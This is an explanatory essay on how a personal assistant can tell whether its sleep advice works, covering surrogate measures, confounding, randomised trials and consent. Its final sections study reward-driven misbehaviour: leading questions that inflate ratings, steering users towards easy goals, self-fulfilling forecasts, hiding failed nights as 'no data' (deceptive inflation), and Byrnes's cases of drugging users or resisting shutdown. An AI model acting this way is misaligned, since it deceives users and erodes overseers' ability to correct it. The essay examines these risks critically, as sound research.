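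This design gives no results until the end, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another comparison. Every day they showed the changed version, for that day only, to a new random group of people who normally saw the standard advertisements. They compared this group with people who had seen the changed version all along, which let them see the learning as it happened.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold et al., 2015) found that people became more or less willing to click on advertisements depending on the quality of those they had seen or clicked before. Their willingness changed quickly at first and then levelled off. Google reduced the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the paper reports that this was good for both users and the business.

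A short experiment can miss most of an effect that builds slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a seven-day experiment measures only about 15% of it (1 − 2^(−7/30)). An effect can also shrink over time. When Pinterest added a notification badge, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the increase later fell to 2.5%.

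But the late results in these cases mostly measure user activity, so an assistant that predicted them perfectly would still be predicting engagement. Judged by engagement, the mental health app in the Mexican trial would have looked like a failure.

### Better practice and worse exams

A school experiment is closer to what a personal assistant does, because it measured something that the students themselves wanted. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether AI help with mathematics practice improves what students can do alone. The randomised trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four sessions of ninety minutes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary version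 of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the main results of the 2024 working paper:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test without help, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
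| Hints only | 127% more | About the same |

Practice scores are normally a reasonable surrogate for exam scores, because a student who solves more problems has usually understood more. But with ChatGPT, a student could solve a problem without understanding it. An index learned from classes without AI would have predicted that both kinds of help would raise exam scores, and neither did. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) suggests in its abstract that students used the model as a crutch.

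The trial covered only a few hours with a 2023 model, and it doesn't show how long the disadvantage lasted. Newer assistants may teach better, but practice scores can become a more misleading early sign as assistants improve, because a stronger model solves more of the practice problems.

Maya could have the same problem. Suppose the assistant talks her through a relaxation exercise every night and she falls asleep in ten minutes instead of thirty. If she wants to sleep well without help in six months, the assistant can't tell much from those ten minutes about whether she's getting closer. It should skip the exercise on a few nights and measure how long she takes to fall asleep then. Bastani and colleagues did much the same by giving the test without AI.

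### Forecasts that companies already use

The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same outcome. To predict how many people will use a product in six months, a company counts how many use it after a week and perhaps multiplies that by a factor learned from past experiments. Participants in the 2026 workshop found that elaborate indices often predict no better. They also preferred simple surrogates because people want to know why a forecast changed, and stop trusting one that nobody can explain.

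The early value works less well when the outcome is rare, such as booking a holiday, or has no natural early version. For example, "sleeping well without help after six months" can't be measured at two weeks. *GAIN* also showed that the early value can be far too high even when it has the right sign.

A surrogate index did better in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Choosing whom to target based on only one to six months of revenue didn't detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

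Companies with many long experiments can also learn from them which early effects lead to which late effects. This is safer than comparing people who happen to have different early signs, because some of those people also differ in ways nobody measured. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, several methods that relied on such comparisons gave biased estimates, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

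But experiments can also mislead when the early and late effects are measured in the same users. If fifty experiments test sleep advice that does nothing, chance will still put more good sleepers in the advised group in some of them. Those groups will fall asleep faster in week two and feel more rested in month six, so early and late differences will be correlated across the fifty experiments even though the advice had no effect. One solution is to split the users in each experiment at random into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that a chance imbalance in one half doesn't affect the result in the other.

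An assistant can also improve its forecast as parts of the late result arrive. Suppose the outcome is Maya's average improvement in how rested she feels over twelve weeks. Earlier users improved by an average of 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between people. Each person's weekly ratings also vary around their own level, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Under Bayes' rule, Maya's own ratings get a weight of n/(n + 4) after n weeks, and the earlier users' average gets the rest. If her ratings have improved by an average of 0.8 points in the first four weeks, the forecast of her level is halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.5.

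After a month, the assistant can use such forecasts to compare two pieces of advice, and keep trying the one it's less sure about. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for recommendations, aiming to optimise for long-term results without waiting for them. The calculation for Maya assumes that her improvement stays level. If new advice usually loses its effect as quickly as Pinterest's badge did, a good first month should raise the forecast much less. The assistant can learn how quickly the effect usually fades only from users it has followed to the end.

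There is little direct evidence on this for assistants built on language models. Sigerson and colleagues mention that chatbots may have a similar problem, where the change would be to the model or its instructions instead of a ranking, but their evidence comes from platforms such as social media, search and streaming. Anderson and colleagues' proposal to reward an assistant for predicted well-being would need a surrogate of this kind, learned from conversations. A conversation predicts someone's life in six months much less reliably than six quarters of employment records predict the next thirty.

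### How to notice that a surrogate has stopped working

Goodhart's law applies once the assistant starts to optimise a surrogate. Maya's assistant learned that people who fall asleep quickly feel more rested. If it chooses advice to make her fall asleep quickly, it could suggest going to bed at one instead of eleven. She would be so tired that she'd fall asleep in ten minutes instead of thirty. At 0.5 points for every ten minutes, the index would predict a one-point improvement, even though Maya would be getting less sleep than before.

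One workshop participant described a similar case. Past experiments might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise activity on day 7 without changing the habit that made it a useful predictor. Participants also thought that an index learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, could mislead when applied to another, such as ranking. They thought it could also go out of date as new experiments become less like the old ones.

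The company can find out only by continuing to collect late results. It can randomly pick some users who got the advice and some who didn't, and ask all of them after six months how rested they feel. It should choose them before it sees their early signs. Otherwise it might follow up mainly with users whose early signs looked good.

The number of people the company needs depends on how large an error it wants to catch. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 people in each group, the estimated effect has a standard error of 0.2. The prediction for the sedative, +0.5 when the true effect is −0.3, would then be off by four standard errors, so the company would almost certainly notice. With 25 people in each group, the same gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If the surrogate gets the direction right but exaggerates the effect, predicting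 0.5 when the truth is 0.3, the company would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing.

A surrogate's error margin usually doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the surrogate is valid. A forecast can have a narrow margin because it leaves out everything the early signs don't predict, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that such margins don't allow for a failed assumption. In the GAIN test, the index had a standard error of 0.6 points after six quarters, half that of the nine-year result. That error would have been just as small if the programme had done harm that the early data missed.

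The company should repeat the check whenever it changes how the assistant chooses advice, since the new version may raise the early sign in a new way. But if developers update the assistant every month and the late result takes six months, each result describes a version that is six updates old. They could keep a random group of users on an unchanged version until the results arrive, but those users would miss any improvements in the meantime. If the developers update that group too, they'll learn how a series of versions turned out, but not which version made the early sign stop predicting the late result.

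## How can the assistant tell whether its advice caused the result?

Suppose the assistant has chosen the right measure and waited for the late result, and Maya does sleep better. Its advice deserves the credit only if she would have slept worse without it. For a reminder on one particular night, the effect is

effect = sleep that night with the reminder − sleep that night without it

The assistant can observe only one of these two quantities. It has to estimate the other from different nights or people, and the estimate will be wrong if those nights or people differ in ways that affect sleep.

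*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help without being asked, bases its whole framework on the principle that an assistant should act only when acting is worth more to the user than staying silent. A high acceptance rate doesn't show that acting was worth more, because people also accept help that makes no difference.

### Asking for help in the worst week

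People tend to ask for help when things are unusually bad. Suppose Maya rates her sleep from 0 to 10 every week. Her long-run average is 6, and she asks the assistant for help after a week she rated 4. If the correlation between one week's score and the next is 0.5, her expected score next week without any help is

6 + 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 5

Part of what made the week bad was temporary, such as a cold or a noisy neighbour, so she can expect to recover half of the shortfall the next week even without advice. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. If each week depends only on the week before, her expected scores after that are 5.5 and 5.75. Useless advice given in the bad week would therefore seem to be gradually working.

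The assistant can double the error by choosing when to give advice. Suppose it gives Maya useless advice after every week she rates 4 and no advice after every week she rates 8. On average, her score rises by one point after the advice and falls by one point when she gets none. An assistant that compared these changes would wrongly conclude that its advice raised her score by two points.

If the assistant knows Maya's history, it can compare next week's score with 5 instead of 4. Suppose she scores 5.5. If her weekly scores have a standard deviation of 1, she would score at least that high about 28% of the time without help, so the extra half point is weak evidence that the advice worked. But the assistant has no history for someone who installs it during her worst month. It could use an average and a correlation from other users, as long as their records didn't also begin in a bad month.

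### People who follow advice are different

*Confounding* occurs when the advice, or following it, shares a cause with the result. Motivation is a common example. Suppose the assistant gives 100 people sleep advice that has no effect. Half of them are highly motivated to sleep better, which makes them more likely both to follow the advice and to improve for other reasons, such as drinking less coffee.

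| | Followed the advice | Didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly motivated | 40 people, 24 improved | 10 people, 6 improved |
| Less motivated | 10 people, 3 improved | 40 people, 12 improved |
| Everyone | 50 people, 54% improved | 50 people, 36% improved |

The improvement rate was 60% among highly motivated users and 30% among less motivated users, whether or not they followed the advice. Followers as a whole had a rate 18 points higher than non-followers because a larger share of them were highly motivated. With a million users, the assistant would measure that difference very precisely but would still wrongly credit the advice.

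Confounding can also make an assistant look harmful. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) considers someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. The assistant's own choices can also cause confounding. For example, Memory Worth gave a helpful note a low score because the assistant used it only before early meetings.

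### Advice the assistant stopped giving

Suppose a bath before bed gives Maya a good night 60% of the time and a podcast does so 50% of the time. The assistant tries each on four nights. The bath has an 18% chance of producing at most one good night. If that happens and the podcast produces two, the assistant will switch to the podcast. The podcast's recorded success rate will then settle near 50%, well above the bath's 25% or less, so the assistant may never suggest a bath again.

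With selective feedback, an assistant that overrates a suggestion keeps making it and eventually discovers the mistake, but one that underrates a suggestion stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

The same thing can happen across a whole platform. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users choosing from items ranked by a recommendation system. The users' tastes never changed, but the ranking influenced what they chose. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more similar than ideal recommendations would have made them, then recovered. When it kept retraining on choices it had influenced, their choices also became more similar than under ideal recommendations, with no corresponding gain in benefit to the users. The users who benefited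 least were generally those whose choices had become most like another user's.

The size of this effect depends on how researchers measure similarity. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the user the algorithm rated most similar, and these pairs could change at every retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) instead pairs users by their true preferences and does not find that every system makes users too similar. However, Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, so that the algorithm did not choose the pairs, and found that every system except random recommendation made users' choices more alike.

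### A trial of AI advice with a control group

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by the UK government's AI Security Institute that compared people who got AI advice with similar people who didn't. The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of adults in the UK, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight-ninths of them, chosen at random, discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while the control group talked about a hobby. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later for a follow-up survey.

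Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which got advice about hobbies from GPT-4o, 59.5% said the same. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including one about sleep, into a single well-being score. The table shows differences in how much that score had changed since before the conversation.

| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
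|---|---|---|
| Personal advice, compared with hobby chat | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Followers compared with non-followers, personal advice | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Followers compared with non-followers, hobby chat | +0.13 | +0.17 |

An assistant that gave only personal advice and learned from the people who followed it would see only the middle row. Three-quarters of its users acted on the advice, and weeks later they felt better than those who hadn't. They also rated the advice about one point more helpful on a five-point scale. The assistant would conclude that it gives good personal advice, but followers in the control group had the same advantage, so the gap isn't evidence that advice about personal problems helps more than a chat about a hobby.

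Only the first row compares randomly chosen groups. Personal advice made people feel slightly worse at first, and the difference at follow-up could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for that later difference ran from −0.07 to +0.04, so a lasting advantage as large as the 0.11 gap between followers and non-followers is unlikely.

This doesn't prove that following advice is useless. Participants chose whether to follow it, and acting on any sensible suggestion, even about a hobby, may do some good. More motivated people may also have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve. Every group in the trial had a conversation, so the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than doing nothing.

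A control group also protects against false alarms. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse. A company that tracked only the users who got advice might have blamed the advice, but the rates were very similar in the hobby group.

In half of the personal-advice versions, GPT-4o could see the participant's background, questionnaire answers and details of the problem. This personalisation was assigned at random, which makes its effects easier to interpret. It raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and people who got personalised advice later scored 0.05 higher on well-being than those who got unpersonalised advice. If the extra followers explained the whole gain, each would have had to improve by about 1.2 (0.05/0.041), over ten times the gap between followers and non-followers. Personalisation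 therefore probably helped in some other way. Luettgau and colleagues think it may have made discussing a personal problem less unpleasant. Even with personalisation, people did no better at follow-up than the hobby group.

Participants reported both whether they followed the advice and their own well-being. Those who want to please the researchers may exaggerate both, which would create a gap in reported well-being between followers and non-followers even if the advice had no effect. For Maya, sleep data from a watch would avoid part of this problem. The trial also tested a single conversation, with extra filters for harmful advice, so it provides little evidence about an assistant that advises someone for months.

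### Why detailed records can't replace an experiment

Even a randomised trial protects against confounding only for what the researchers assign at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. But people chose how long to chat, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

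In one study, people who chatted longer with a chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The longer chats may not have caused these changes. For example, someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and chat more as a result. Similarly, if Maya's longest conversations with her assistant come before her worst nights of sleep, the conversations may be keeping her awake, or she may be talking to it because she can't sleep.

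A revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The March 2025 version reported some, such as less loneliness with voice than with text, but only after adjusting for time spent chatting. This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned condition affected how long people chatted. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day in each condition therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text.

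Average loneliness also fell slightly during the study. Fang and colleagues point out that they had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the change.

Perhaps an assistant that knew enough about each user could adjust for everything else that affected the result. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this idea with 663 advertising experiments at Facebook. In each one, Facebook withheld the advertisement from a random control group, which gave a trustworthy estimate of its effect. The researchers ignored the control group and tried to recover the same estimate by comparing people who had seen the advertisement with people who hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, interests and past purchases.

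They used two methods, matching and double machine learning. Matching compares people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't but who, judging by those facts, were about equally likely to see it. Double machine learning also predicts how likely each person was to buy, and corrects for differences in that likelihood. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the number of people who took an action, among those who saw it.

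| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, even the better method's median estimate was nearly five times too high. Gordon and colleagues blame the available data more than the methods. Facebook picks advertisements using detailed, constantly changing predictions about who will respond, and it usually doesn't keep all the information behind each choice. Without that information, nobody can work out why one person saw the advertisement and a similar person didn't.

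An assistant that suggests whatever it expects to work for Maya would create the same problem. But its developers, unlike an outside analyst, can change how it chooses suggestions and what it records.

### Leaving some choices to chance

The simplest way to find out what Maya's nights would be like without reminders is to skip the reminder on some nights, chosen at random. The chance doesn't have to be the same every night. Suppose the assistant thinks reminders matter most before an early meeting, so it sends one with 80% probability on those nights and 20% on others. Over 200 nights, it might record the following:

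| | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Early meeting next day | 80 nights, 32 good | 20 nights, 4 good |
| No early meeting | 20 nights, 18 good | 80 nights, 64 good |

Maya had a good night on 50% of nights with a reminder and 68% of nights without one. The reminders look harmful because the assistant sent most of them on difficult nights. *Inverse probability weighting* corrects this by dividing each good night by the probability of the choice the assistant made:

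with a reminder: (32/0.8 + 18/0.2) / 200 = 65%

without a reminder: (4/0.2 + 64/0.8) / 200 = 50%

The reminders therefore raise Maya's chance of a good night by 15 percentage points, the average of their effects before early meetings (20 points) and on other nights (10 points). The assistant knows the probabilities used in this division because it set them itself. The same division can correct for biased replies to follow-ups, but the company has to estimate the probabilities in that case.

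Weighting fails if the assistant never leaves the choice to chance. If it had sent a reminder before every early meeting, it would have no data on how those nights go without one. Very small probabilities are also a problem. A good night that followed a choice with a 2% probability counts as 50 good nights, so it can dominate the estimate.

When the assistant chooses a suggestion, it must also record the probability of choosing it. A language model that just writes a suggestion doesn't produce a reliable probability for it. The developers could have the model propose two suitable suggestions, use a random number to choose between them, and store both along with the odds. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to at least log which recommendation system was running when users made their choices. In a preliminary test, they found that when a system retrained repeatedly, weighting could make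 users' choices less alike and more useful to them.

Even if the assistant sends reminders at random, Maya chooses which ones to follow. The assistant should therefore compare all the nights when it sent a reminder, including those when she ignored it, with the nights when it didn't. If it left out the ignored reminders, motivation would confound the comparison again. Suppose she follows 60% of reminders and the ones she ignores have no effect. If sending a reminder has an average effect of 15 points, then following one has an average effect of 15/0.6, or 25 points, on the nights she does. Gordon and colleagues used the same reasoning in their experiments, where about 77% of the people who could have seen an advertisement did.

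### How HeartSteps randomised its suggestions

Health researchers have used this approach on phones for about a decade. The HeartSteps app works with an activity tracker to encourage inactive adults to walk more. According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, its developers ran a six-week *micro-randomised trial* to measure how suggestions affected the activity that followed. Such a trial repeatedly randomises, for each person, whether the app acts.

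*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a 42-day study in which an app decided at random, up to five times a day, whether to send each of 37 adults an activity suggestion. Participants picked the times, which were about two and a half hours apart. This gives up to 210 decisions per person and up to 7,770 in total.

The app never sent a suggestion when a person was unavailable, for instance because the sensors showed that they were already walking. An analyst has to leave those moments out, because counting them as "no suggestion" would put people who were already walking in the comparison group and make the suggestions look useless or harmful.

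A suggestion can also have effects that last beyond the next walk. The fifth one in a day may get somebody moving but make them more likely to ignore the app the next day. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a learning algorithm for the second version of the app that tracks the burden of suggestions with a "dosage" variable and uses it to estimate how a suggestion now will affect later results. In simulations based on the first trial, the algorithm performed better than a standard bandit algorithm, which considers only the immediate result.

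Measuring can also burden the user. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses HeartSteps data from 42 participants to simulate an app that decides each day whether to ask its user a question. Always asking worked best when the questions did no harm, but never asking worked best overall when they slightly reduced the user's commitment to being active. An algorithm that learned when to ask fell behind at first, then gained faster than the one that never asked. The burden of asking Maya every morning how she slept may likewise outweigh the value of her answers.

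The second HeartSteps trial lasted a year, and *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* explains that a Fitbit sent activity data to the app automatically. Even so, getting enough good data on one person is hard. For *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, researchers selected ten of the participants, partly because they were missing less than 40% of the important measurements.

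### How long a trial on one person takes

Maya's assistant could run a trial on her alone, for example by choosing at random each evening whether to remind her at 10:00 or 10:30. This works if each night's reminder affects only that night. A fixed getting-up time may take several days to have an effect, so to test one, the assistant would have to randomise whole weeks and perhaps ignore the first few days after each switch. That would give it only one data point a week.

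Suppose the earlier reminder gives Maya a good night 50% of the time and the later one 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the assistant needs

nights per option = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

That is 770 nights, or more than two years, and Maya's job and bedtime may change in that time. If the later reminder gave her a good night 70% of the time, the assistant would need only about 91 nights per option, or six months in total.

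The assistant can detect an effect sooner if it records amounts rather than yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a reminder adds 30 minutes to Maya's sleep, and her sleep typically varies by an hour from night to night. To detect the effect by comparing average minutes slept, the assistant needs about 63 nights with reminders and 63 without. If it records only whether she slept more than her usual amount, it needs about 100 of each.

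If the assistant skips the reminder less often, Maya loses less sleep but the trial takes longer. Skipping one reminder in ten, the assistant would need about 350 nights to learn as much as it would from 126 nights split evenly between reminder and no reminder, but Maya would go without a reminder on only 35 nights instead of 63.

The 5% standard is also stricter than some decisions require. Suppose that after 30 nights of each option, Maya has 15 good nights with the earlier reminder and 18 with the later one. If the assistant had no reason to favour either time beforehand, the probability that the later one is better is about 78%. This would be poor evidence for a scientific claim, but it's a good enough reason to choose 10:30, since a wrong choice would do little harm and Maya can change the time whenever she likes.

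### Learning from many short trials

If 770 users each spent one night in a randomised trial, with half getting the earlier reminder and half the later one, the assistant's developers could learn by morning which reminder works better for the average user. But Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide harm to a particular group, and that looking for such groups can produce unreliable findings unless researchers plan the analysis well.

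The developers can learn how much users differ if each user runs a short trial. Suppose many people have 14 nights with a reminder and 14 without, and their nights vary by an hour. Each person's estimated effect then has a standard error of 60 × √(2/14), or 22.7 minutes, which is too uncertain to be much use by itself. Suppose the estimates average 15 minutes across users and have a standard deviation of 30. Chance accounts for part of that spread, and what remains is the true variation between people:

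√(30² − 22.7²) ≈ 20 minutes

If Maya's own trial gave an estimate of 40 minutes, the assistant should weigh it against the average:

weight on her own result = 20² / (20² + 22.7²) ≈ 0.44

best estimate for Maya = 0.44 × 40 + 0.56 × 15 ≈ 26 minutes

Her result would get more weight if she had more nights of data. If people hardly differed, with a true standard deviation of only 5 minutes, her result would get a weight of about 0.05 and the estimate would be 16 minutes. The HeartSteps algorithm learned separately for each participant, but *Personalized HeartSteps* notes that sharing data could speed up learning if participants were similar enough, especially for people who joined late.

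Pooling doesn't remove confounding that all the users' records share, so the developers have to randomise the short trials before they pool them.

### Consent, and choices that shouldn't be random

The participants in the second HeartSteps trial gave informed consent, and a university ethics board approved the study. Maya agreed to evening reminders, but that doesn't mean she agreed to let her assistant skip some of them to see what happens. Tang and colleagues propose that an assistant keep a separate record of what the user has authorised, and change it only when the user explicitly grants, changes or withdraws permission, not when the user accepts a suggestion.

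Before a trial, the assistant should tell Maya which options it will choose between, how long the trial will last, what it will record and how she can stop. Knowing about the trial may affect her answers. If she expects to sleep badly without a reminder, she may say she feels tired on those mornings even if she slept well. Her expectations are less likely to affect her watch's readings, although worrying about a missing reminder could keep her awake. The assistant should therefore interpret the result carefully, but it still shouldn't run the trial in secret.

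The assistant can reasonably choose at random when it doesn't know which option is better, Maya would accept either, and she can easily undo the result. Choosing between two reminder times meets all three conditions. The assistant shouldn't leave to chance whether to warn her about a dangerous combination of medicines, give her urgent help, or tell her the truth, because it already knows which option is better. If she takes a prescribed sleeping pill, she and her doctor should decide whether to try a different dose.

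The assistant can't experiment with some choices because they can't be repeated or undone. If Maya asks whether to leave a job that keeps her awake, the assistant can't randomly assign her weeks with and without the job and compare her sleep. Large studies of other people may help, and so may asking her what is different on the nights she sleeps well. But if she leaves and then sleeps an hour longer, the assistant should record both facts without recording that its advice was right.

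## Does learning from outcomes remove the incentive to manipulate the user?

Maya's assistant can use its record of how she slept after its advice to correct what it believes about her, as it did when a week of watch data moved its estimate from 50% to 64%. Its developers can also turn the record into a reward, so that training strengthens whatever the assistant did before a good score. Both count as learning from outcomes, but only training on the reward gives the assistant an incentive to raise the score in any way that works.

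Suppose the assistant expected Maya to sleep seven hours and her watch recorded six. If the assistant only updates its beliefs, a short night is as useful as a long one, because it can learn something about whether reminders help from either. If developers reward it for Maya's sleep, the short night lowers its reward for whatever it did that evening. In the earlier notation, belief updating estimates P(θ | x, a, y), while outcome reward trains the assistant to choose the advice a with the highest expected y.

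An assistant can pursue high ratings even if nobody retrains its language model. It could keep notes on which remarks came before high ratings from Maya and choose later remarks to get more high ratings. To avoid this, it has to treat a rating as evidence about her sleep and choose advice for its expected effect on the sleep itself.

### Scoring well without helping Maya

Suppose the reward depends on how rested Maya says she feels each morning and how often she meets her goal. The assistant could influence her report by asking, "You had a solid night. How rested do you feel?" If that wording adds half a point to her usual rating of 6, the reward rises even though her sleep hasn't changed.

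The assistant could also steer Maya towards an easy goal. She asked for seven hours of sleep a night, which she gets on 40% of nights, but she is already in bed by midnight on 90% of them. If the assistant persuades her that a regular bedtime is what matters, its success rate more than doubles without any change in her sleep.

The assistant could also change what the user wants. If it tells her often enough that everybody her age is tired, she may become content with six hours of sleep and rate the same sleep higher.

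Finally, the assistant could make its own prediction come true. Suppose Maya has a good night 55% of the time when the assistant makes no forecast. Her chance of a good night falls to 20% if it tells her to expect a bad one, because she lies awake worrying, and rises to 70% if it tells her to expect a good one.

A false belief can sustain itself in this way without any reward, even when the assistant uses accurate data and has no motive to harm the user. Suppose the assistant watches silently for a week and sees only three good nights in seven. With a 55% chance of a good night, about 39% of weeks would be that bad or worse. It concludes that bad nights are more likely and starts to forecast them. The chance of a good night then drops to 20%, the assistant's belief settles there, and every further week confirms it.

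A reward for accurate forecasts would strengthen the incentive to manipulate the user. If the assistant states the true probability p, its average squared error is p × (1 − p).

| What the assistant tells Maya to expect | Chance of a good night | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A bad night | 20% | 0.16 |
| A good night | 70% | 0.21 |

A reward for accuracy would favour the gloomy forecast, which is more accurate. But the cheerful forecast would be better for Maya in this case, and a reward for good nights would favour it.

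Belief updating can also lead to the other three problems, but only by accident. A cheerful question may inflate Maya's ratings and make the assistant overestimate how well its advice works. Daily talk about sleep figures may make her care more about them, and the user model will store this as her own preference. But nothing in belief updating makes the questions more cheerful over time, whereas training on outcome reward reinforces such accidents because they raise the score.

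### Rewards built from heart rate and sleep

In the best-known proposal for outcome reward, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. They say that experts now usually judge an answer before anyone has tried it, so a system trained on those judgements can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

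Their alternative is a *grounded reward*, which comes from what happens in the world. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's could use exam results. Users' reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as how tired the user felt after exercise.

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to turn the user's goal and the available measurements into a reward, and adjusting the network according to the user's satisfaction. For Maya, the network might start by rewarding hours of sleep and daily steps. If she complained that the evening walks were exhausting her, it would give steps less weight. The assistant would optimise the measurements from day to day, and a small amount of user feedback could guide a great deal of this learning by determining which measurements counted.

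They argue that this could make such systems safer, because an agent could notice that its behaviour was causing distress and people could correct a bad reward step by step. They also admit that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

Steven Byrnes argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would fail for very capable agents. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for positive feedback could pressure the user into giving it. Byrnes argues that adjusting the mixture of rewards doesn't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous.

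Developers normally fix such problems by switching the system off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while, then fail once an agent can plan to avoid being switched off. He is writing about future agents that learn almost everything by reinforcement. He says today's language models get much of their behaviour from human text, which gives some reason to think their apparent kindness is real.

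The chapter argues that the reward can adapt before the damage is serious. Silver made a similar point in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that a distress signal is another measurement the agent can manipulate.

Maya's assistant can't force her to exercise, so the extreme cases aren't very relevant, but a milder version of the objection does apply. Her satisfaction is an approval signal, with the weaknesses that the sycophantic GPT-4o update exposed. It can correct the reward only when she notices that something is wrong. If her watch counts lying still with a phone as sleep, she may be delighted with a month of excellent but inaccurate sleep figures.

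### When the user sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when people judge an AI system without seeing everything it did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A user who isn't suspicious enough of an empty log will prefer it to one that shows the error, so training will teach the assistant to hide errors.

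Suppose Maya's assistant writes her a weekly sleep summary. She slept seven hours on four nights and five hours on the other three, an average of 6 hours 9 minutes. The summary gives the four good nights and marks the rest "no data". If Maya assumes her watch was charging and those nights were like the others, she'll believe that she averaged seven hours. Lang and colleagues call this gap the overestimation error:

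overestimation error = the larger of 0 and (value as it appears to the person − true value)

Here it is 51 minutes a night. If Maya's ratings follow what she believes, training on them will reward the missing data.

The paper names two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the system looks better by making the person overestimate it more. In *overjustification*, it corrects the person's underestimate of it but does worse by their own standards. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Maya's assistant would overjustify if it kept her up at night with a long report on its usefulness.

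They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. It also assumes that people choose sensibly given what they believe, apart from some noise, which overstates how sensibly people choose.

Developers can do better if they model what the person could see. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best action, while training that accounted for the missing information found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the person believes about the parts they can't see. Even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough, because people who want different things can give the same feedback.

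Lang and colleagues mention a harder case that their mathematics doesn't cover, where the AI itself reports the result. Their example is a system that manages someone's money and tells them it is growing when it isn't. Personal assistants ordinarily report results too, and Maya will often hear how she slept from the same assistant that advised her.

### When the user's wishes change

Even complete and accurate records can't settle whether an assistant has helped if it has also changed what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained for her future satisfaction and has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging healthy meals. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly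 satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

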